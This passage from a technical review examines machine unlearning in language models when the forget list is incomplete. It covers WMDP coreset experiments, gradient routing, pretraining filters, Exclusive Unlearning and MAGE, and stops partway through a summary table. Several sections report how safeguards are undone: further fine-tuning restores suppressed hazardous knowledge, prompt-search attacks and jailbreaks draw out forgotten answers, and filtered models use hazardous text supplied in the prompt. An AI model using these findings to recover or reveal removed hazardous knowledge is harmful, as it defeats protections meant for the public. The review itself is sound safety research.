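If facts share features, well-connected facts should react to unlearning differently from isolated ones. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a network that links people, places and events whenever the source texts mention them together. The Harry Potter network has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links. They then scored each question by the entities it names:

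$$\text{score}=\sum_n \text{freq}(n)\times0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often entity $n$ appears in the question, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest central entity. If a main character and someone two links away each appear once, the question scores $1+0.85^2$, or 1.72.

Before unlearning, four models answered questions with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations between score and correct recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After Who's Harry Potter, which trains a model to replace specific answers with generic text, the correlations fell to 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a loss that keeps other outputs stable, they turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models were now less likely to recall highly connected facts than less connected ones.

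Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. Gradient ascent works through the forget set one example at a time, and each step disturbs weights that many facts in the set share. The facts that depend most on those weights are damaged most. Suppressing every answer equally would shrink the correlation toward zero but not reverse it.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities while asking for the same fact. After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, naming more entities raised correct recall from 11% to 69%. After gradient ascent, naming more lowered recall from 13% to 4%, while naming fewer raised it from 37% to 62%. They take this as evidence of cause and effect, but it most clearly shows that wording affects recall. Extra names give an intact model more hints, but they also give a topic detector more cues, so topic recognition could explain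 the drop after gradient ascent as well as shared weights could.

Some of the numbers don't fit the reversal. In the rewriting experiment, questions with low scores started at 13% recall after gradient ascent and questions with high scores at 37%, but a negative correlation would imply the opposite. Questions that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official...") had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent they drew out more facts than the plain questions did in all eight combinations. The negative correlations are also small, accounting for only 2% to 6% of the variation in recall. In one case, Who's Harry Potter cut the largest model's recall about senators only from 55.5% to 50.6%, so the positive correlation there may have survived because little unlearning took place.

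The study didn't separate questions whose answers were in the forget data from questions whose answers weren't. If shared weights explain the spread, forgetting from gradient ascent would spread most to well-connected facts that appear in every account of an event, such as Challenger's failed seal, and least to obscure details. That could be a problem for removing hazardous knowledge, because a developer who wants to remove specialist knowledge may care most about those details.

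### What broad suppression is worth

*Position* (2026) argues that the term "unlearning" should apply only to methods that imitate a model retrained without the data, and that suppression methods, which produce refusals or scrambled outputs, need other names. It allows that suppression may be suitable when the aim is only to stop a model from disclosing something, which is often what a developer wants.

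Broad suppression is useful when people can use a model only through a chat window or an API, because they can't retrain the model or block its noise. A detector that covers most questions about a field also blocks access to facts missing from the corpus, which a perfect fact-by-fact eraser would have left available. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly requires. However, it is hard to know how much the suppression covers, since a question that avoids the usual vocabulary may not set off the detector, as probably happened with SUITE's indirect questions.

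Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them its weights. In a reply to Arditi's note, a WMDP co-author said the WMDP paper had mainly considered this case, in which the company can apply unlearning after the customer's training. If the company unlearns first, the customer's training may undo the suppression. The co-author was also no longer sure that RMU should count as an unlearning method.

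Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further after unlearning, and facts that disappeared for a common reason can then return together. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, forgetting from gradient ascent spread almost completely to the unlisted Enron details, but further training brought back 54.7% of them and 54.3% of the listed ones. After the same kind of training, the original model produced 60.6% of the details, and a model that had never seen them produced 13.1%.

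The pattern was less even for the birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's fictional authors. After gradient ascent, the model stated none of the listed or unlisted facts, and further training brought back 26% of the listed facts but only 9% of the unlisted ones. In both experiments, researchers had taught the model the facts shortly before. For hazardous knowledge of the kind in WMDP, no published test seems to have left facts out of the unlearning, confirmed that the model had stopped stating them, and then checked whether retraining on the listed facts brought the unlisted ones back.

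## How small a forget corpus can be

A model that has learned to recognize a topic may not need many examples of it. Pal and colleagues tested this by training on random subsets of the WMDP forget corpus. Training on 5% of the corpus lowered accuracy on WMDP's questions about as much as training on all of it. They call this the coreset effect, because a coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives nearly the same result as the whole.

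The full forget corpus in this experiment was already small. Pal and colleagues define 100% as the 600 texts used in the standard RMU run, so 5% is 30 texts and 1% is six.

The table gives accuracy (%) for Zephyr-7B. The results for random subsets are averages over five draws.

| Forget corpus | Texts | WMDP biology, RMU | MMLU, RMU | WMDP biology, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
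| Whole | 600 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| Random 10% | 60 | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| Random 5% | 30 | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |

The cybersecurity results were similar. RMU lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 26.4% with the whole corpus and to 26.7% with a random 5%. NPO lowered it to 31.8% and 32.8%, respectively.

Small subsets need more passes through the data. RMU makes one pass through the whole corpus, but Pal and colleagues used 10 passes for the 10% subsets, 20 for the 5% subsets and 100 for the 1% subsets. The total amount of training stayed the same, with repeated texts in place of new ones. For example, 20 passes through 30 texts process as many texts as one pass through 600. With only six texts, RMU took more than 70 passes to match the result from the full corpus.

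Unlearning with so few texts is also some of the best evidence that forgetting reaches facts missing from the forget data. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses, Zephyr knew about 53% of the 1,273 biology answers before unlearning and 4% after RMU training on 30 texts, a loss of about 620 answers. If it had forgotten only facts stated in those texts, each text would have had to state about 21 of the answers. With six texts, each would have had to state over 100. That is implausible, particularly since WMDP supplies only fragments of its articles, as *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Most of the lost answers must have been absent from the training texts, though the model may still know them and only have stopped giving them.

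Pal and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained on the Harry Potter books. The model's score for continuing passages word for word fell from 99.6 to 5.4 after RMU training on the whole forget set, and to 4.0 after training on a random 5% of it. A model that had never trained on the books scored 14.3, so unlearning suppressed the text more than leaving it out of training would have.

### Choosing the texts and keeping only keywords

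Pal and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the texts more carefully. GRAND picks the texts with the largest effect on the weights during unlearning. MODERATE sorts texts into clusters and picks those at a typical distance from their cluster's centre. MIN-K% PROB picks texts that the model seems to have memorized. With RMU and 5% of the biology texts, these methods brought accuracy to 27.4%, 26.2% and 30.5%, compared with 28.0% for random choice. Accuracy with random subsets had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the gains from GRAND and MODERATE could easily be chance. At 10%, all three methods did slightly worse than random choice.

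Better data selection may do more to preserve a model's general usefulness than to increase forgetting. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10 or 20 examples of what the model should forget and computes the average direction in which they push the weights. It then searches a mixed collection for a small set of texts that together push in the same direction. For the retain set, it subtracts that direction from the remaining texts' gradients and chooses a varied sample. This preserved more of the model's general usefulness than earlier selection methods did, with about the same amount of forgetting.

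To find out why so few texts are enough, Pal and colleagues reduced them to keywords. They had OpenAI's o1 model mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease, then kept only those words, in their original order. RMU training on these lists produced most of the forgetting that the full texts did. In one example, the resulting model responded to a passage about bacteria with gibberish.

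The keyword lists contain almost no complete statements, so the model could hardly have unlearned particular facts from them. The prompt for choosing keywords also did not distinguish between dangerous and ordinary biology. A random 5% of the texts contains about 14% of the corpus's keywords, and Pal and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why small subsets work.

The keyword experiment has limits. Training on keywords took 300 passes, 15 times as many as training on the 5% subsets. The experiment used only RMU, so it doesn't explain why small subsets work with NPO. The keywords also stayed in order, so neighbouring terms could still indicate which concepts are related.

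### A field or its vocabulary

The coreset effect has two possible explanations. A few samples may be enough to specify a whole field because the model already groups the field's facts together. Or the benchmark may reward a model for reacting to the field's vocabulary, regardless of what knowledge it retains. These explanations overlap, since vocabulary is one way a model recognizes a field, but they predict different results for a dangerous question in everyday words. The model should fail the question under the first explanation but may answer it correctly under the second.

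Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning depends on the meaning of the forget texts rather than on surface patterns of words. They damaged or rewrote WMDP's biology texts before using them for RMU training. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 32.3% with the original texts, 31.4% with rewritten texts and 33.8% with texts in which 30% of the tokens were randomly masked. Heavier masking made unlearning less effective. The models trained on altered texts missed mostly the same questions as the model trained on the originals, with more than 93% overlap.

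I don't think this evidence supports their conclusion. In the example they print, the rewritten text keeps 94.5% of the important terms, so a model that reacts to vocabulary would also be unaffected by the rewriting. They also found that training on the important terms alone worked about as well as training on the full texts, as we would expect if the model were reacting to vocabulary. The overlap in missed questions is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model misses about two-thirds of the test, and even unrelated errors would overlap a good deal. For example, two models that both always answered "A" would miss exactly the same questions.

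SUITE provides more direct evidence that unlearning can affect unrelated questions through shared vocabulary. Peleg and colleagues asked models that had unlearned the Challenger disaster which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The answer, L, requires no knowledge of space travel. After training on the older-style data, in which the word appeared only in the forget set, every method except JensUn++ produced a wrong answer or gibberish.

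However, a model that reacted equally to all biological vocabulary would fail ordinary biology exams. After CUT training, Zephyr lost its knowledge of virology but kept its knowledge of college biology, so it must have reacted to something narrower. For small subsets, Pal and colleagues report only the MMLU average, which could hide losses in individual subjects. If the average is over subjects, the 1.8-point drop after RMU training on 30 texts could reflect a 34-point drop on each of three of the 57 exams. On the present evidence, the vocabulary reading explains RMU's results better, but whether it also does so for NPO is an open question.

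Pal and colleagues suspect that the texts in current forget sets repeat much of the same information, and they conjecture that the coreset effect would shrink significantly if the examples were independent. News articles should be more independent than chapters of a novel, and the results for news were less consistent. NPO cut word-for-word recall from 58.3 to zero with the whole set of articles, but only to 20.5 with 10% of them and 7.4 with 5%. However, the small subsets also received only about a twentieth as much training, which may be the real reason recall stayed higher.

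One drawback of small subsets is that the unlearning can be easier to undo. Pal and colleagues took models that had unlearned WMDP with NPO and trained them on up to 600 examples of school mathematics or news. The forgotten answers partly came back, and in some cases they came back faster and more fully in models that had unlearned from small subsets. They suggest that new training can undo the unlearning when it uses more data than the unlearning did. An attack that searches for prompts to draw out forgotten answers raised accuracy about as much after unlearning with 5% of the texts (21 points) as after unlearning with the whole corpus (22 points).

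### When an incomplete list fails

Earlier research on image classifiers suggested that an incomplete list could be almost useless. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study how to repair a model after someone has corrupted part of its training data and the developer has found only some of the corrupted examples. If $S_m$ is the set of corrupted examples and $S_f$ the part that the developer has found, the fraction found is

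$$\alpha=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 10% to 100% in two kinds of test. In the poisoning test, they added a small white patch to some training images and labelled them all as one class, so the model learned to predict that class whenever the patch appeared. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

Retraining from scratch without the known bad images did nothing against the poison until the developer had found at least 80% of them. Only 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, so about 100 remaining images were enough for the model to learn the wrong rule. In the confusion test, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the bad images. The results were therefore more mixed than *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) suggests when it summarizes this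 work as showing that existing methods degrade rapidly below 80%.

Selective synaptic dampening shrinks weights that matter much more for the known bad data than for the rest. It removed the poison's effect when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned data. It worked because a few weights linked the patch to the wrong class. It also lowered accuracy on other images by about 9 points on one dataset and 3 on another. It didn't work at all in the confusion test, where the damage was spread over many weights.

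The main difference from WMDP is that in the image experiments, the examples the developer missed stay in the training data, so the model is retaught some bad examples while it unlearns others. On WMDP, the unused virology papers are in neither the forget corpus nor the retain set, so nothing in the training pushes the model to keep what they contain. A developer who accidentally left many hazardous texts in the retain set would be closer to the situation in Goel and colleagues' experiments.

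The two tasks also have different criteria for success. A model that unlearns WMDP only has to stop giving the right answer, so random answers would count as complete success. A repaired classifier must give the right label. Goel and colleagues tested a method that makes the classifier's output random on the known bad images, and it did poorly because random labels are still wrong.

### Private details at every corpus size

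Chen and colleagues studied personal details in the Enron emails, varying the share included in the forget data from 5% to 100%. With gradient ascent and NPO, including only 5% reduced direct recall of both included and omitted details to below 1%. The retain set consisted of news articles, so training didn't reteach the omitted details.

This experiment also complicates the conjecture about independence, since knowing one person's phone number doesn't help predict another's. But the questions shared a template, so a proper test would need facts that share neither information nor wording.

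A larger list sometimes made the forgetting harder to reverse. After gradient ascent, further training brought back 31% of the listed details and 32% of the unlisted details when the forget data listed half of them, compared with about 54% when it listed 20%. After NPO, further training brought back close to 57% with either list size. A small list can therefore look sufficient in a test of direct recall even when a larger one would make the forgetting last longer.

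Unlike Pal and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found a large benefit from careful selection. They chose the 10% of details whose gradients best matched the average gradient for the full set. After gradient ascent on this 10%, further training brought back 32% of the details, about as few as after unlearning a random half or the full set. However, calculating the average requires all the details, so a developer with an incomplete list couldn't use the method in this form.

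### Number, coverage and wording

A corpus can be small in three ways. It can contain few documents, cover few subtopics, or express its facts in few wordings. The coreset experiments mainly reduce the number of documents, and random choice tends to preserve the range of subtopics. If a subtopic makes up a share $s$ of the corpus, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen documents all miss it is about

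$$(1-s)^n$$

If a corpus has ten equally common subtopics, a random sample of 30 documents has only a 4% chance of missing a given one. The chance rises to 74% for a subtopic that makes up 1% of the corpus. A random 5% of WMDP's texts probably touches most of the large subtopics, so successful unlearning with that sample doesn't show that a developer could safely leave one out. The result for six texts is stronger evidence that unlearning spreads between subtopics, because six texts on one subtopic each would leave at least four of the ten uncovered.

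In several experiments, adding documents to the forget set didn't always improve coverage. *Confess What You Know* compares automatically built forget sets with the 400 questions originally used to teach a model about 20 fictional authors. The largest set had 4,000 questions but scored only 0.195 on the paper's measure of agreement with the original facts, where 1 is a perfect match. Another set improved when the researchers cut it from 757 questions to 300 by removing those whose answers the model didn't reliably know.

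When a model can infer a fact from others, it matters which facts the forget corpus contains. In a further test of DUMIC, the method that looks for facts supporting each target, Wang and colleagues compared adding supporting facts with adding more examples about the targets. Both approaches used 236 training examples and five passes. With NPO and a retain loss, the score for broken chains was 0.883 with supporting facts and 0.716 with more target examples. Adding supporting facts also did better with the other four methods, but with all five it changed more of the answers about neighbouring facts. Wei and colleagues found that increasing the number of targets from 50 to 100 left supporting facts largely intact unless the model's general usefulness also declined.

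The most relevant evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from synthetic textbooks. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini divide a field into ten subdomains, list 20 points per subdomain for each of four reader levels, and write five short chapters on every point. They split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest. For comparison, they had the model list key facts about the field.

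On Mistral-7B, RMU cut WMDP biology accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9% with either the expert corpus or the textbooks, and to 45.7% with the list of facts. On Llama-3-8B, which started at 71.0%, accuracy was 27.8% with the expert corpus, 49.2% with the textbooks and 71.2% with the list. Each RMU run used at most 400 examples, regardless of corpus size, so the number of examples can't explain these differences. In cybersecurity, the list of facts did slightly better than the expert corpus on Mistral.

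Zhu and colleagues then simplified the textbooks step by step. They scored each version by averaging the relative fall in WMDP accuracy with the relative change in general abilities. In biology, the score fell from 17.8 to 13.5 when they removed the lists of points, and to 12.7 when they also removed the reader levels. It rose to 14.2 when they removed the subdomains as well. In cybersecurity, it stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 throughout. Variety seems to help in biology, but each step changes both the content and the wording of the texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' rewritten texts test wording more directly, and a single rewrite of each text made almost no difference to RMU. SUITE's gains from better training data suggest that wording matters more when the forget data consists of short questions.

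### Leaving out whole subtopics

An experiment on a harmless topic could separate the three factors. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget six accidents in crewed spaceflight: Apollo 1, Soyuz 1, Apollo 13, Soyuz 11, Challenger and Columbia. The developer could train a copy of the model on each of four corpora, using the same amount of training each time.

| Corpus | Different documents | Accidents covered | Versions of each document |
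|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| Small | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Reworded | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| Narrow | 60 | 3 | 1 |

No corpus would contain the test facts. Comparing the broad corpus with the small one would show the effect of having fewer documents. Comparing the small corpus with the reworded one would show the effect of varied wording, and comparing the broad corpus with the narrow one would show the effect of coverage. The narrow test should then be repeated with the two groups of accidents swapped, because some accidents may be easier to forget than others.

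If a few subtopics specify the whole field, training the model to forget Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and Challenger should also make it forget Columbia, however the question is worded. If the model reacts to vocabulary, it should fail questions about Columbia that mention a shuttle or a crew but answer some that avoid those words. It should also have trouble with harmless questions about the Dodge Challenger or the god Apollo. If forgetting stays within each subtopic, the model should still answer most questions about Columbia.

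In the main test, the retain set must not cover the omitted accidents. A further run could add a few texts about them to it, to imitate a developer who had overlooked them. The developer would also have to search the forget texts for mentions of the omitted accidents, since histories of one shuttle accident often discuss the other. Retraining each model on the three covered accidents would show whether its knowledge of the omitted ones came back.

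The same design would work for WMDP biology if experts sorted its questions and texts by subtopic. With ten equal subtopics, leaving one out of the forget corpus would provide only about 127 test questions, giving a margin of error of 8 points at 30% accuracy. Leaving out five at a time would reduce the margin to less than 4 points, though any duplicate questions would widen it.

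## Methods that do not need a complete list

Standard unlearning starts with a trained model, whose knowledge of a subject may be spread across its weights. Gradient routing is applied during training and controls where the model stores that knowledge. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserve part of a network for a subject, direct what the model learns from labelled texts on that subject into the reserved part, and delete that part after training.

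### Gradient routing and absorption

A language model learns by predicting the next word, measuring its error and passing a correction backward through the network. Gradient routing leaves the prediction alone and changes the correction. If $L$ is the error on a text $x$, and $v$ is a unit that feeds into later units $u$, the altered correction is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(x)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}(x)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(x)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(x)}{\partial v}$$

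The developer chooses a weight $\alpha$ for each text or word. A weight of 1 gives ordinary training, and a weight of 0 blocks the correction.

With complete labels, a developer could leave the labelled texts out of the training data. Routing is useful when labels are incomplete, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled texts creates features in the reserved part of the network that help predict text across the whole subject. The model also uses those features to predict unlabelled texts on the subject, so it makes smaller errors on them and they change the rest of the network less. The correction to the score of the right next word has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. If the reserved features raise $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9, the correction shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1.

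In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model (28 million parameters) on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about trees. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, 20% of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed words to them more strongly the more typical the words were of the forget set, so "tree" got the strongest routing and "bird" a weaker one. They then varied the share of tree stories that carried a label and treated the unlabelled ones as stories to keep.

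Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the model's error on tree stories more than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, filtering withstood the retraining best. A rival method that uses separate modules for labelled and other text failed whenever labels were missing. Its two modules never work together, so absorption cannot occur, and the module for other text has to learn about trees from the unlabelled stories.

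Some of the extra error came from damage to the model's general language ability. The more stories Cloud and colleagues routed, the worse the model did on stories without trees. In their sample stories, a model trained on filtered data continued an opening about a big oak tree with a fluent story about an oak named Bob who goes to the store for thread. It seems not to have known what an oak was. The routed model wrote fragments such as "The tall Chir, a tiny birds". Prediction error goes up in both cases, so a higher error doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or can no longer write properly.

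The unlabelled stories also resembled the labelled ones, since only the label was missing. Cloud and colleagues ran a harder test of whether a few narrow labels can capture a wide subject. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part raised the error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology papers (by 1.69). They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two of the papers to see whether the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on the other biology papers and 0.03 above on ordinary text.

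Leaving the 20 words out of the calculation made little difference. Loss still rose by 0.17, so the effect reached words that nobody had labelled. But that is only about a 19% increase in perplexity, and Cloud and colleagues report no question-answering scores for this model.

### Localizing knowledge despite labelling errors

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It sorts the training data into three groups. Texts labelled as dangerous update only the reserved weights. When the model processes texts known to be safe, the reserved weights are switched off, which teaches it to work without them. All other texts train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

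For a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much the rest of the network learned from them:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same error}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens but ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever gets through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

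These numbers are impressive, but Spanish and English are much easier to tell apart than hazardous and ordinary biology. The unlabelled stories were also a random sample, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the texts that look least like its examples. The reserved features may help least on those missed texts, in which case absorption would be weakest on the texts the developer most needs it to cover.

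Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text changes each group of weights. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights. However, the model had been trained with perfect labels, so this result shows that absorption works once the knowledge is in place but does not show whether it develops reliably when labels are wrong from the start.

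A more realistic experiment aimed to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article a topic. For comparison, a weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues converted each model's error into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it. In the table, 95 means an ordinary model reaches the same error with 95% less computation, and a negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one.

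| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The filters improved the model's performance on other subjects because the saved computation went to training on them. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, although its training data still included medical and chemical articles from which a model could learn some biology. It also kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The biology test consisted of articles that the classifier had labelled as biology, so it doesn't measure knowledge of biological facts that appear only in articles labelled as other subjects.

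The RMU version of this model returned to the ordinary model's level after retraining on 13 million tokens of biology text. Recovery took 85 million tokens after the weak filter and 92 million after either the strict filter or SGTM. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general ability.

Masking could in principle give a developer two models from one training run, a full one for approved users and a reduced one for the public. But with the settings above, the full model was also poor at biology, as if it had received 85% less training. Looser settings cut that figure to 30% but made the removal less complete (88 instead of 99). All these models are too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the method's effect on hazardous knowledge is untested in this work.

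### What a filter misses

*Deep Ignorance* applies filtering to much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The filter started from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which the researchers selected from those a language model had extracted from about 15,000 of WMDP's biology forget papers. The strict version drops any document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. A looser version sends such documents to a classifier, which keeps some of the harmless ones.

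The term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in the researchers' test set, but it probably catches a smaller share on the open web. Most of the hazardous test documents were WMDP papers or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. About a thousand were real web pages, but the researchers chose these from pages the term list had already flagged. The published figures imply that the list missed about 194 documents whether or not the web pages are counted, so it missed none of the web pages. The researchers do not estimate how many hazardous web pages contain none of the terms.

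Only 44% of the documents the list flagged in this test were hazardous. The share is probably lower on the web, where hazardous text is much rarer than in the test set. The filter catches unlisted documents partly by removing a lot of harmless scientific text.

The filtered models still answered some WMDP questions. On the 868 biology questions that models can't easily guess from the choices, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%, still well above chance. In another test, the model never saw the choices together, and the researchers checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy on that test fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance.

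The researchers suspect that the multiple-choice format lets models use general strategies for picking an answer. Extra practice with the format raised accuracy by only about two points for both the filtered and the unfiltered model, so unfamiliarity with it was not limiting the filtered model's score. A model that knows ordinary biology can also rule out some wrong answers by reasoning, and text that the filter missed may have taught it other answers. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

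The knowledge that the filter did keep out was hard to restore. Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the WMDP papers, over ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the protections applied after training, had no effect on the filtered models. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and did well on questions about a paper when the researchers included its abstract. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together.

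Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Filtering also requires training a new model, which costs more than running the filter. The contract for all of the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

### Specifying only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the task around. The developer lists what the model should be able to do, and the method tries to remove everything else. It needs no forget corpus because the model writes its own. At each step, the model generates varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text toward giving every word the same probability. Ordinary training on the permitted material continues alongside. The combined loss is

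$$L=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's own distribution over texts, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If a prompt leads to nearly uniform predictions, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish.

Sasaki and colleagues preserved the models' ability to answer medical questions and tested them on harmful requests combined with 20 types of jailbreak. For comparison, they unlearned 40,000 listed harmful examples using the same medical retain data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer on one of their two jailbreak sets.

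| Model | Original | Medical training only | Listed examples | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

Unlearning the listed examples blocked every harmful request made without a jailbreak. Many jailbroken requests still succeeded, since they were disguised and no longer resembled the listed examples. Exclusive Unlearning stopped nearly all of the jailbroken requests, and average accuracy on four medical exams stayed within about three points of the original models'. Results were similar when the method preserved mathematics instead of medicine.

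When Sasaki and colleagues kept only medicine, the models lost most of their other abilities. The largest model's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to below 1%. The losses were uneven, however. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the four models kept between 45% and 71% of their above-chance accuracy. Many of the general questions the models still answered correctly concerned health or biology, which they represent in much the same way as medicine.

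This is a serious problem for hazardous biology, because the method protects knowledge close to the permitted uses. A developer who keeps medical knowledge may also keep the virology next to it. The harmful requests in the experiment were far from medicine inside the model, and Sasaki and colleagues did not test WMDP.

The forgetting is also easy to reverse. Further training on 400 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%. The method therefore mainly suppresses the harmful abilities, and it suits only models that customers can't train further.

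### Asking the model for its own list

A developer may know the name of a target but not the facts about it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, have the model supply the facts. Their method, MAGE, works as follows:

1. It asks the model about the target ten times and extracts the people, works and events in the answers.
2. It keeps the items that appear in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark, and asks about each of them in connection with the target. This produces a weighted graph two or three links deep.
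3. It follows random paths through the graph, favouring strong links, and has the model write a question about each link. The answer is always the target. For Taylor Swift, one question asks who released "Blank Space" in 2014.
4. It writes similar questions about neighbours, such as Ed Sheeran, to mark what the model should keep.

The questions then serve as input to any standard unlearning method. For real people, building the graph took an average of 88 rounds of up to ten queries each, or nearly 900 queries per person. For TOFU's invented authors, it took about 14 rounds.

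The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with NPO, averaged over eight famous people. The first two score columns show how much of the correct answers the model reproduced, and TriviaQA is a general trivia test. All scores are percentages.

| Source of the forget data | Target | Neighbours | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.8 | 69.0 | 40.6 |
| Wikipedia and GPT-4o | 36.9 | 45.3 | 15.3 |
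| Direct questions to the model | 68.4 | 67.9 | 46.6 |
| MAGE | 33.0 | 40.4 | 16.6 |

MAGE's data did slightly better than data built from Wikipedia, and simply asking the model to write questions about the person had no effect. But the forgetting was not selective, as MAGE lowered the target score by 51%, the neighbour score by 41% and the trivia score by 59%. Much of the effect may therefore be a general loss of recall. Gradient ascent with training on the neighbour questions had a smaller effect, but it also lowered the trivia score proportionally more (39%) than the target score (28%).

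TOFU provides a complete list for comparison. Before unlearning, the correct answers had an average probability of nearly 100%. NPO lowered this to 4% with TOFU's own questions, 7% with MAGE's questions, and 44% with direct questioning. Gradient ascent produced a wider gap between the complete list and MAGE's questions, with averages of 4% and 15%.

### What the model does not volunteer

MAGE can only list what the model mentions. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of mentioning a certain fact. With ten answers and a 20% threshold, the fact must appear at least twice, and the chance of that is

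$$1-0.95^{10}-10\times0.05\times0.95^{9}\approx0.09$$

A fact with a 30% chance of appearing in each answer gets onto the list 85% of the time. Questions about related items give a rare fact more chances to appear, but someone who already suspects the fact can ask about it directly.

In one comparison from the TOFU results, MAGE's list covered six of eight profile entries, including the birth year and an award, but missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations. Direct questioning of the same model covered only three entries, but one of them was the parents' occupations. Combining the two methods would have left only the author's gender uncovered.

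Forgetting may spread to facts that are not on the list, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they varied the share of true statements in MAGE's forget data from none to all, the results of gradient ascent hardly changed. If false statements about a person work as well as true ones, the training must be acting on something broader than the listed facts, perhaps the person's name. But forgetting was weaker when the forget data covered less of what the model knew, so this spread did not make up for the missing facts.

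MAGE would be even harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, because it starts from a named person and a field such as virology has no comparable centre. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to list the hazardous facts it has learned. If it did produce the list, the list would itself be hazardous, and the developer would have to keep it secure.

### What developers must know in advance

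Each method moves the problem of the incomplete list somewhere else.

| Method | What the developer must specify | Where unlisted knowledge is likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unlearning | Example facts or documents | Far from the examples, or in unfamiliar forms of question |
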